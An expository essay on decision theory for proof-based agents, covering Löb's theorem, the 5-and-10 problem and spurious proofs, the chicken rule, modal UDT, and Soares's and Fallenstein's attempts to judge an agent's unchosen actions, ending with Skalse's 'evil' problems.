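| Reply | Bet on the laws | Newcomb on the past | Bet on "$D$ and $R$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage-style | endorse | both boxes | accept |
| Williamson and Sandgren, with impossible worlds alone | endorse | both boxes | accept |
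| Fusco (the verdicts she defends, with the zeros kept) | endorse | both boxes | reject |
| McNamara | endorse | one box | reject |
| Sandgren and Williamson, requiring certainty | deny | both boxes | reject |
| Kment | endorse | one box | reject |
| Hedden, with Lewis's counterfactuals | deny | both boxes | reject |
| Hedden, with Dorr's counterfactuals | endorse | one box | reject |
| Joyce, if extended to all three | deny | both boxes | reject |

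Only the replies that give weight to impossible combinations accept the conjunction, by 0.8 to 0.2. On all the others, rejecting it scores 1.

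## Programs that reason by proof about their own actions

The agent in Elga's two cases could suppose that the laws or the distant past were different. Supposing this does not help an agent that is a known program, like the robot that read its own source code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, say that no satisfactory theory yet describes an environment in which a deterministic program does something other than what it actually does.

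The usual model of this situation has two programs: U, which computes the world, and A, the agent. U runs A at some point, uses the result, and returns a utility. Neither program takes any outside input, so what each returns is a fact of arithmetic. Each can also contain a complete description of both programs' code, through a programming trick called quining. "A = 5" will mean that A returns 5, and likewise for U.

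A can't choose by running U, because U would run A, which would run U again, and so on forever. A has to reason about U instead. In proof-based updateless decision theory (proof-based UDT), it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u" and picks the action with the highest u. In Wei Dai's original updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a whole policy, a function from possible observations to actions, but the problem arises even with a single action.

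The approach has an advantage when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a causal decision theorist assigns probability $p$ to the other player cooperating, she values cooperating at $2p$ and defecting at $2p+1$, so she defects. A proof-based agent can deduce from the code of U that both players run A. It proves "if A cooperates, U = 2" and "if A defects, U = 1", so it cooperates.

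But the "if" in these statements is the material conditional, so every statement about an action A doesn't take is vacuously true, and A may be able to prove some that sound false.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its formulas can describe programs and PA's own proofs, both coded as numbers. The formula □φ means that φ is provable in PA.

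One might expect PA to prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for every φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for those φ that it proves anyway:

$$\text{if } PA\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } PA\vdash\varphi.$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

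*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives a small example. Let φ be "2 + 2 = 5". Since PA can refute φ, the statement "φ is not provable" is equivalent to "if φ is provable, then φ". So if PA could prove that φ is not provable, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove φ. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove even that it never proves 2 + 2 = 5, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

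The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. PA proves that ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Assume that PA also proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose that ψ is provable. Then PA can check the proof, so it also proves □ψ.
2. From ψ and □ψ, PA proves φ. So if ψ is provable, φ is provable too.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, which gives it □ψ → □φ. Combining this with □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
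4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, PA proves φ.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this choice in *Embedded Agency* to show how a program can go wrong by reasoning correctly about itself. The agent is a program A, and its environment is a program U that returns whatever A returns. A spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to some amount x and taking the \$10 leads to some smaller amount y. If it finds one, it takes the \$5. Otherwise, it takes the \$10.

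A does find such a proof, though it seems that it never should. Let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then A, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof of P. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the \$5.
3. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is vacuously true, because A ≠ 10. Therefore P is true.
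4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of A and U, so PA can carry them out. PA proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. So A does find a proof of P, and it takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is a valid proof that A gets nothing if it takes the \$10, and it works only because A does not take the \$10. A can't discover the mistake by checking the proof, since P is true and every step is correct. A also never takes the \$10, so it never sees what would happen if it did.

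People manage this choice easily. Demski suggests why in a reply to a reader of *Decision theory*, a post version of the argument that shares its title with Salamon's. Someone who knows she will take the \$10 might find it hard to imagine taking the \$5, and might even conclude that she would have to be blind to do it. Her odd belief does no harm, because she takes the \$10 anyway. The program's equally odd belief is about the better option and keeps the program from taking it.

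The derivation can be blocked at step 2, where PA must prove that A will find the proof and act on it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they made this easy by designing A to treat the two bills differently. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that treats them more equally. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove would result from taking that bill. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded amount.

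Suppose the first value this agent asks about is \$5 for the \$5 bill and \$0 for the \$10 bill. If PA proved A ≠ 10, it would also prove "if A = 10, then U = 0". The agent would then record 0 for the \$10 bill and 5 for the \$5 bill, so it would take the \$5. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if A ≠ 10 is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the \$5.

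The true statement "if A = 10, then U = 10" is also provable. The agent is vulnerable to the argument only because PA can use the agent's search order to prove that it would reach the spurious statement first. Benson-Tilsen notes that this step cannot be available for every search order and both bills, since PA could then prove A = 10 in the same way and would be inconsistent.

### Valid proofs from a bad searcher

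Searching for the shortest proofs first works only if U is simple. When U returns whatever A returns, for example, an agent that searches this way takes the \$10, because the genuine consequences of its actions are easy to prove.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post, shows why. It credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and gives an explicit example, in which action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. If a separate program Q gives A a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. Let X be the statement "if A takes action 1, then U = 5, and if it does not, U is at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and gives it to A if it finds one. If X is provable, then A takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so A ends up with 5.

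A checked the proof and found no error, so checking proofs for validity is not enough. Q does not need to be malicious either. Suppose that U carries out a long calculation before returning the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better now has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof can ignore it, because A never reaches that part of U, and so may be much shorter. If the calculation ended in 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead A to the right action for the wrong reason.

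Some uncertainty about the situation does not automatically help either. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still fail in the usual way within that 95%.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a way to stop an agent from proving in advance which action it will take. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

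Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. Such a device can also determine whether a statement is provable, because a program that searches for a proof stops only if there is one. The agent works as follows:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
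2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u for which PA proves "if A = a, then U = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 never determines A's action if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If PA proved that A would not take some action, A would take such an action, and PA would have proved something false. So for each action, PA proves neither that A takes it nor that A doesn't.

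The chicken rule removes the spurious proofs. Suppose that PA proves "if A = 10, then U = 10", which follows from the code of U, and also proves "if A = 10, then U = 0". Together these imply A ≠ 10, which PA cannot prove. So the agent finds exactly one utility for each action, the correct one. The earlier derivation fails because it needed "if A ≠ 10 is provable, then A ≠ 10". Under the rule, a proof of A ≠ 10 would instead make the agent take the \$10.

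Slepnev applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. U runs A once to decide whether to put the million in the opaque box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. PA proves from U's code alone that one-boxing yields \$1,000,000 and two-boxing yields \$1,000. The chicken rule ensures that PA proves no other values, so the agent takes one box.

Someone who assumes that PA is sound can follow this argument and predict what A does, though PA cannot prove that prediction. The rule prevents only the agent's own proof system from proving what the agent will do. An observer with the stronger assumption can prove it, so the problem of vacuously true implications returns when she uses them to judge the agent.

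A program can include an instruction for what to do if it proves that it will take the \$5. If the instruction is to take the \$10, the program never proves that it will take the \$5, provided that its proofs are sound. Under *Decision theory*, a reader raises the apparent paradox of a program acting against a correct prediction of its own behaviour, and Nesov replies that the contradiction shows that the situation was never actual.

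Benson-Tilsen is less comfortable with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The natural version tells an agent to take any action it assigns probability 0, but in one framework this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

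Scott Garrabrant points out that the rule was designed for a system that proves everything that follows from what it has proved. A theorem prover without this property might prove "I take the \$5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the \$5". The conjunction would not trigger the rule, but it could complete the Löb argument just as well.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT avoids harmful spurious proofs without a separate chicken rule. It starts with the best possible outcome, goes through the actions in order, and takes the first one for which PA proves that taking it leads to that outcome. If there is none, it repeats the search with the next-best outcome, and so on down the list. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

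Suppose the agent considers the \$5 bill before the \$10 bill. It first checks whether PA proves "if A = 5, then U = 10". If PA did, the agent would take the \$5 and get 5, and PA would have proved something false, so no such proof exists. The agent then checks "if A = 10, then U = 10", which PA proves from the code of U, so it takes the \$10.

The same argument works for any number of actions. Whenever modal UDT acts on an implication, it takes the action in the first part, so the implication cannot be vacuously true. Since PA is sound, the agent gets the outcome in the second part. Its search therefore cannot stop at an outcome better than any action yields, and if PA proves that some action yields the best available outcome, the search cannot continue past that outcome. A spurious proof that a good action leads to a bad outcome has no effect, because the search ends before it reaches the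 bad outcome.

Spurious proofs may still exist. If the agent considers the \$10 bill first, the answer to its first question is yes. PA can then prove A = 10, so it can also prove A ≠ 5, and therefore "if A = 5, then U = 10". This conditional is false in any sense that matters for choosing, but it doesn't affect the choice because the agent has already taken the \$10.

The word "modal" refers to provability logic (GL), a logic for reasoning about □ without the details of arithmetic. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate a program into it. Let $a$ mean that the agent takes the \$10, and let $o$ mean that U returns 10. If the agent considers the \$10 first and otherwise takes the \$5, the two programs become

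$$a\leftrightarrow\Box(a\to o),\qquad o\leftrightarrow a.$$

Replacing $o$ with $a$ gives $a\leftrightarrow\Box(a\to a)$. Since $a\to a$ is provable, $a$ is true. In general, the agent's formula mentions its own action only inside a □, because the agent has to reason about U by proof, whereas U can run A. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such circular definitions have a solution. An ordinary computer can find this solution and so work out what these agents would do, even though nobody could build the oracle they use.

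### Benson-Tilsen's result

Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent that knows its own search order could do without anything like the chicken rule. This is the earlier agent that records an amount for each action, now with an oracle and any finite number of actions. Its utility depends only on which action it takes, and PA can prove the true outcome of the action the agent takes.

Let $u_i$ be the true outcome of action $i$, and let $f_i$ be the outcome that the agent checks first for that action. The agent always records either $f_i$ or $u_i$. If it records anything other than $u_i$, then PA proves two different outcomes for the action, and therefore proves that the agent does not take it. PA then also proves "if A = i, then U = f_i", and since the agent checks that statement first, it records $f_i$.

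It follows that only the first questions matter. Suppose that action $b$ is better than action $c$, and ignore ties. With two actions, the agent wrongly takes $c$ exactly when

$$u_c>f_b\quad\text{and}\quad f_c>f_b.$$

If PA proved that the agent would not take $b$, the agent would record $f_b$ for $b$. Whatever it recorded for $c$ would be higher, so it would not take $b$. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent will not take $b$. In the 5-and-10 example, $f_b$ was 0 while $u_c$ and $f_c$ were both 5.

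An agent that must do well whatever the true outcomes are can avoid this only if its first questions ask about high enough outcomes. Suppose outcomes can be arbitrarily good, and let $b$ be the action whose first question asks about the lowest outcome, $f_b$. If $f_b$ is finite, there is a possible universe where another action $c$ has an outcome above $f_b$ and $b$ has a still better one, but the agent rejects $b$. So no finite first question is safe, and the agent must begin by asking whether each action leads to an outcome better than any possible one, written ∞.

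U never returns ∞, so PA can prove "if A = b, then U = ∞" only by proving A ≠ b. If it did, the agent would record ∞ for b and then take an action recorded as ∞, which PA had proved it would not take. Checking ∞ first therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken in this sense is the only search strategy that guarantees these agents the best available outcome. When there is a greatest possible outcome, the agent can check that one first, much as modal UDT does.

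The claim of uniqueness is slightly too strong when there are only a few possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent first asks whether $b$ yields 5 and whether $c$ yields 10, taking $b$ if the records are equal. It can wrongly reject $b$ only if $c$ yields more than 5, in which case $c$ yields 10, the best possible outcome. It never wrongly rejects $c$, because its first question about $c$ concerns a higher outcome than its first question about $b$. This agent therefore always does as well as possible without asking about 10 first for both actions. The proof requires two different outcomes above the one in the lowest first question, and here there is only one.

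The result also concerns a guarantee across all universes of this kind. An agent with a different search order can still do well in a particular universe, as the agent in the 5-and-10 problem would if it first checked whether taking the \$10 bill yields 10. The agents are also very simple, since they reason only by deduction about a universe whose code they know, using an oracle that identifies every provable statement. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "some small evidence" that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs must limit their self-knowledge, and takes it as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

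There is a further restriction on all these methods, which is that PA has to be able to prove where the actions lead. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe where it cannot. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so action 1 seems to be the better choice. But PA proves that it yields 0:

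1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves A = 1.
3. PA therefore proves U = 10. Since U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U returns 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This spurious consequence differs from those in the 5-and-10 problem because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it could, it would also prove that some statement is unprovable, and hence its own consistency. So the example is a counterexample to a natural test, related to a conjecture of Garrabrant's, under which a consequence is spurious only if its easiest proof begins by proving that the agent does not take the action. The same weakness appears in an altered 5-and-10 problem and in the Troll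 Bridge puzzle. An observer who judged the agent by what PA proves would conclude that it was right to settle for 5.

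## Judging another agent's unchosen actions from outside

Proof-based UDT decides what to do by searching for proofs, so its "if I take this action" is a first-person counterfactual. Someone who asks whether the agent should have acted differently needs a third-person one. Fallenstein drew this distinction in *Third-person counterfactuals* because work on modal UDT relied on both. The agent's definition contains only first-person counterfactuals, but proving that the agent chooses well requires third-person ones to compare its action with those it didn't take.

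A single method might work both for an agent evaluating its own options and for an observer evaluating another agent's. Given a way to evaluate any agent's options from outside, a programmer can write an agent that applies it to itself. An observer can also take the method one agent uses to evaluate its own options and apply it to a different agent, as Soares tried to do with proof-based UDT in *A different angle on UDT*.

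### What the observer has to supply

Soares asks for a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and identifies the best action available to that agent, however the agent actually chooses. The procedure would also show how an agent should decide, since the agent could approximate it using its own model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein want the procedure as a definition of "the best available action", so nobody would need to be able to run it.

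Before judging an agent's unchosen actions, an observer has to say, among other things, where the agent is in her description of the world. This is not always obvious. Soares and Fallenstein mention a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. An observer who drew the system's boundary around the intended circuit would have missed how it worked. An agent that runs on several machines at once raises the same problem.

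She also has to say what the agent observes. If she is judging its policy, the possible observations determine which policies there are, and she shouldn't blame the agent for failing to respond to something it could not detect. Finally, she has to list what it could have done. A deterministic program's code determines one output, so she cannot find the alternatives by running it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. If the rock isn't one, it is hard to say how complicated something has to be before we can sensibly ask what would have happened if it had chosen "High".

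An observer who has the agent's code and a complete description of the environment can search for proofs that a certain output leads to a certain outcome. Such a proof accounts for every place where the environment runs the agent's code, so she does not have to find those places herself. She still has to decide which program is the agent and which outputs count as its options.

### An agent that always returns Low

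Soares assumes that the observer has settled these matters and has ranked the possible outcomes. His procedure, GlobalUDT, then takes an environment U and an agent A and does the following:

```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each option s:
        if PA proves "if A = s, then U = u":
            recommend s
recommend a default option
```

This is the same search that modal UDT uses, except that A can now be any program. Suppose A has the options Hi, Med and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1, and its code simply returns Low. We want the procedure to recommend Hi. But PA can easily prove that A returns Low, so it can refute "A = Hi" and "A = Med", and anything follows from either statement.

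| Supposed output | Intended payoff | Payoffs that PA proves would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 3 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Med | 2 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |

GlobalUDT starts with the best outcome, 3. It cannot prove that Low leads to 3, but it can prove this for both Hi and Med, so it recommends whichever of those two it tries first. If it tries Hi first, its recommendation is right only by luck. If the payoffs of Hi and Med were swapped, Med would be the best option, but the procedure would still recommend Hi.

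The chicken rule is no help to the observer here, because she cannot add it to a program that somebody else has already written.

Soares thinks that, intuitively, a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals should pick out Hi, but he doubts that this is possible, or even meaningful, without more context. One reason for doubt, given in a reply to his post, is that the environment may contain a second program with the same code as A. In that case, supposing that the code returns Hi leads to a payoff of 3 if we change only A, a payoff of 1 if we change both programs, and no payoff if we change only the other one.

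### Why the procedure works on an agent that uses it

GlobalUDT does much better when A is proof-based UDT, which is just GlobalUDT applied to its own code. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that the agent then gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. As with modal UDT, the agent takes whichever action its search stops at, so the implication it acts on cannot be vacuous.

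We can check this with the same three payoffs. Suppose that the agent tries Med first, then Hi, then Low. Its first question is whether PA proves "if A = Med, then U = 3". Since U is 3 only when A returns Hi, this statement is equivalent to "A ≠ Med". If the answer is no, the agent goes on to Hi, and PA proves from the code of U that Hi leads to 3. So it never gets as far as asking whether Med leads to 2, and PA can prove that

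$$A=\text{Med}\ \leftrightarrow\ \Box(A\neq\text{Med}).$$

If PA proved that the agent doesn't take Med, the agent would take Med, and PA would have proved something false. Someone who assumes that PA is sound can therefore conclude that the agent takes Hi. PA cannot prove its own soundness, so from the equivalence above it can prove only that the agent takes Med if and only if PA is inconsistent. A proof in PA that the agent doesn't take Med would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

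Suppose the observer uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, while the agent still uses PA. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that the agent does not take Med. It follows in ZFC that if the agent took Med, it would get 3. If the observer tries Med first, she recommends Med to an agent that has already taken the better option. Her proofs are all valid, but because she knows more mathematics than the agent, her supposition that it takes Med is contradictory.

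Even an observer who uses PA can recommend the wrong option if she tries the options in a different order from the agent. If the agent tries Hi first, the answer to its first question is yes. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent takes Hi and therefore not Med. An observer who tries Med first will then recommend Med. GlobalUDT succeeds on proof-based UDT because the observer and the agent carry out the same search.

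### Fallenstein's test

Fallenstein asks a more modest question than Soares does. She asks what would have happened if the agent had taken a given action, and she allows the answer to be "I don't know".

She represents an agent with $m$ options as a list of formulas $A_1,\dots,A_m$, where $A_i$ means that the agent takes action $i$. The environment is a list $U_1,\dots,U_n$, where $U_j$ means that the $j$-th best outcome occurs, so outcome 1 is the best. In each list, GL proves that exactly one formula is true. (For formulas like these, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves the corresponding statement of arithmetic.) According to Fallenstein, action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ if

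$$GL\vdash A_i\to U_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad GL\nvdash\neg A_i.$$

The second condition excludes implications that hold only because the agent provably does not take the action.

We can picture this using the models of PA, the mathematical structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others have extra, infinitely large numbers, and in some of these "PA is inconsistent" is true, because one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model, so Fallenstein evaluates an action by looking at all the models in which the agent takes it. With at least two possible outcomes, there are three cases.

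| What GL proves | Models in which the agent takes action $i$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $A_i\to U_j$ for exactly one $j$ | there are some, and all have outcome $j$ | action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ |
| $\neg A_i$ | there are none | no answer: too few counterfactuals |
| $A_i\to U_j$ for no $j$ | there are some, with different outcomes | no answer: ambiguous counterfactuals |

The agent that always returns Low falls under the second row for both Hi and Med, so the test gives no answer where GlobalUDT gave an arbitrary one. Fallenstein thinks this is reasonable. In her notation, Hi and Med both become ⊥, which is always false, and Low becomes ⊤, which is always true. Suppose the formula for some outcome is then ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). Some of these symbols may stand for the agent's output and others may just be part of the environment, but the formula does not show which. We would need to know that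 before we could change the agent's output and leave the rest alone.

Fallenstein gives an example of the ambiguous case, in which action 1 brings the better of two outcomes if PA is consistent, and action 2 brings it if PA is not. Suppose that modal UDT considers action 1 first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, every statement counts as provable, so the agent gets a yes to its first question, takes action 1 and ends up with the worse outcome. In some other models it takes action 1 and gets the better outcome, so the test gives no answer for action 1. In reality the agent mistakenly takes action 2, but the observer can at least tell from the missing answer that she has no reason to expect a good choice.

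Because of this caution, the test gives no answer about the unchosen actions of any ordinary program that eventually stops, including the robot that simulated its own code and got X. PA can prove what such a program returns by following it step by step, so it can also prove that the program does not return anything else. The test can evaluate unchosen actions only for agents like modal UDT, whose behaviour depends on whether certain proofs exist, because PA often cannot prove that a proof does *not* exist.

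### When modal UDT passes

For modal UDT, the test gives enough answers to support a theorem. Fallenstein calls an agent and its environment "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, the agent is optimal if the action it takes leads to an outcome at least as good as any of the others do. Modal UDT is always optimal in this sense:

1. Let $j$ be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let $i$ be an action that leads to it.
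2. Suppose that the agent's search stopped at a better outcome $j'$, with action $i'$. Then GL would prove $A_{i'}\to U_{j'}$. Since every action leads to something, GL does not prove $\neg A_{i'}$. So $i'$ would lead to $j'$, and $j$ would not be the best outcome after all.
3. The search must therefore continue as far as outcome $j$. It stops there, at action $i$ if not before, because GL proves $A_i\to U_j$.
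4. So the agent takes an action that leads to outcome $j$.

This leaves out some cases in which the agent obviously does well. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, if modal UDT considers the \$10 bill first, PA proves that it takes the \$10. There is then no model in which it takes the \$5, so the situation is not fully informative, even though the agent has made the right choice. (An explicit chicken rule would have prevented PA from proving this.)

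Fallenstein therefore weakens the condition. A situation is "sufficiently informative" if it is fully informative or if there is an action that GL proves leads to the best outcome. In the second case, modal UDT stops searching while it is still looking for proofs about the best outcome, so it gets that outcome even if some other proof at that stage was vacuous.

The new condition fails only when some action has ambiguous counterfactuals. If an action instead has too few counterfactuals, GL proves that the agent does not take it. GL then also proves that taking it would bring the best outcome, which makes the situation sufficiently informative.

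Fallenstein calls her result "rather trivial", and it looks circular as a defence of modal UDT. The observer evaluates actions by looking for the same implications that the agent used to choose between them. If these implications misrepresent an action, they will mislead the observer and the agent in the same way.

### The altered 5-and-10 problem

Fallenstein then constructed a case where this happens. An agent can take either of two actions. Action 2 always pays \$5. Action 1 pays \$10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two actions and $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ for the outcomes from best to worst, the problem is

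$$P_1=a_1\wedge\neg\Box\neg a_1,\qquad P_2=a_2,\qquad P_3=a_1\wedge\Box\neg a_1.$$

The penalty looks harmless. Because PA is sound, it never proves that an agent will not take an action that the agent does take, so anyone who takes action 1 gets the \$10. For example, an agent that takes action 1 without thinking about it gets \$10, because replacing $a_1$ with ⊤ turns $P_1$ into $\neg\Box\bot$, which truly states that PA is consistent.

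Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets \$5. The reason is that PA proves

$$A_1\to\Box\neg A_1,$$

or in words, "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". By Löb's theorem, it is enough for PA to prove this statement on the assumption that the statement is provable:

1. Assume $\Box(A_1\to\Box\neg A_1)$. The worst outcome, $U_3$, is $A_1\wedge\Box\neg A_1$, so it follows that $\Box(A_1\to U_3)$.
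2. Now suppose that the agent takes action 1. It asks about outcome 1 for each action, and then about outcome 2 for each action. PA proves $A_2\to U_2$ from the definition of the problem, and it can verify that this proof exists. So the search ends with action 2 and outcome 2 at the latest.
3. The agent can therefore have taken action 1 only because $\Box(A_1\to U_1)$ or $\Box(A_1\to U_2)$.
4. Both of these conflict with step 1, because the three outcomes exclude one another. If PA proves that action 1 brings two different outcomes, it proves that the agent does not take action 1. So $\Box\neg A_1$.
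5. Steps 2 to 4 show that $A_1\to\Box\neg A_1$ follows from the assumption in step 1. PA can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves $A_1\to\Box\neg A_1$ without the assumption.

PA therefore also proves $A_1\to U_3$, which means that action 1 yields nothing. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove that it doesn't, and PA would be unsound. The agent therefore cannot take action 1 and takes action 2 instead.

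We can now apply Fallenstein's test, which was supposed to catch spurious implications. For action 2, GL proves $A_2\to U_2$ and does not prove $\neg A_2$, because the agent does take action 2. For action 1, GL proves $A_1\to U_3$ and does not prove $\neg A_1$. If it did, it would also prove $A_1\to U_1$, and the agent would have taken action 1 at the first step of its search. Each action therefore leads to exactly one outcome, so the situation is fully informative and, by the theorem, modal UDT has acted optimally.

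The test gives no warning because it only checks that the agent takes action 1 in some model. Such models exist, but in all of them PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but its search has a similar effect. In these models, the agent takes action 1 because of the supposed proof that it doesn't. The altered problem gives no payoff in exactly these circumstances. So the observer evaluates action 1 only in situations that could never arise.

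Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar fault in evidential decision theory. Suppose an agent will almost certainly make a poor choice, and will make the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it makes the best choice, its hardware has probably been damaged. An evidential decision theorist counts that damage against the best choice, even though making the choice would not have caused the damage.

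Intuitively, the observer should hold fixed the fact that PA does not prove $\neg A_1$, which she can know by assuming that PA is sound. If she adds $A_1$ to that fact, she gets $U_1$, and so the \$10. But assuming soundness also lets her prove that the agent takes action 2. The supposition that it takes action 1 then contradicts what she knows, which is the same problem she had with the agent that always returns Low. Any theory strong enough to correct PA's wrong answer about action 1 leaves the test with no answer.

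A stronger *agent* does solve this problem. Suppose that modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", while the penalty still depends on what PA proves. If this agent can prove that action 1 pays \$10, it takes action 1, and PA can prove that it does. If PA also proved that it doesn't, PA would be inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out. So the penalty does not apply and action 1 pays \$10. By Löb's theorem for the stronger system, the agent can prove that action 1 pays \$10 without assuming that this is provable, so it takes action 1. However, Fallenstein points out that one can set an analogous problem for the stronger system.

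### Replacing the agent or changing its output

The agent that always takes action 1 gets \$10 in the altered problem. Comparing modal UDT with that agent uses what Fallenstein calls a physical counterfactual, in which we replace the original agent with another and see how well the new one does. Such comparisons never require a contradiction, because each program does what its code makes it do. A logical counterfactual instead asks what would have happened if the original agent's output had been different. The observer's original question was about the logical kind, so the \$10 result is not enough to show that modal UDT made a mistake.

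The two kinds can disagree completely, as in what Fallenstein calls "evil" problems. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives an example with money. Let XDT be any decision theory. An agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box contains \$1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and contains \$2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this. Let YDT be a theory that recommends the opposite of what XDT recommends here.

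| XDT recommends | In the opaque box | A follower of XDT gets | A follower of YDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| the transparent box | \$2,000 | \$1,000 | \$2,000 |
| the opaque box | \$0 | \$0 | \$1,000 |

A physical comparison is between entries in the same row, and in both rows the follower of XDT gets \$1,000 less. If XDT permits either box, the opaque box is empty, and an agent who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT. XDT could be any theory, so no theory is unbeatable in this sense.

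A logical comparison uses the entries in the third column. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get \$1,000, and if it recommended the opaque box, they would get nothing. Its followers therefore do as well as they can when XDT recommends the transparent box, even though the opaque box contains \$2,000.

One might object that the problem is unfair to XDT. Skalse replies that it does not penalise anyone for following a particular theory, since two agents who take the same box always get the same amount. It is also possible to win. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if agents can use XDT at all. They do not have to predict the agent, as they would in Newcomb's problem.

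Another reply is that the two agents do not face the same problem. Skalse calls two situations physically equivalent if they have the same states, actions, consequences and payoffs, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. The followers of XDT and YDT are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows which theory she follows, they have different expectations about what they will do, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent. If epistemic equivalence is what matters, YDT has not beaten XDT at the same problem. But we must then also give up some familiar comparisons in Newcomb's problem, because a causal and an evidential decision theorist who know their own theories can each work out what is in the opaque box, and will reach different answers.

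Skalse also considers the logical reply, that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would otherwise get nothing. He finds this plausible but incomplete, because we would not want to tell the follower of YDT that she was wrong to take the \$2,000. So the rational choice would have to depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems.

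Fallenstein's version of the evil problem uses provability logic to formalise an argument by drnickbone, a LessWrong writer. The environment compares the actual agent's action with what a chosen decision theory does in this same problem. If the two actions differ, the agent gets the best outcome, and if they match, the second best. (This is not viciously circular, because the theory refers to the environment only inside a □.) For the agent that the problem was designed to punish, the two actions match whatever it does. By her test, it would have been punished for any other action too, so on the logical comparison it has done nothing wrong.

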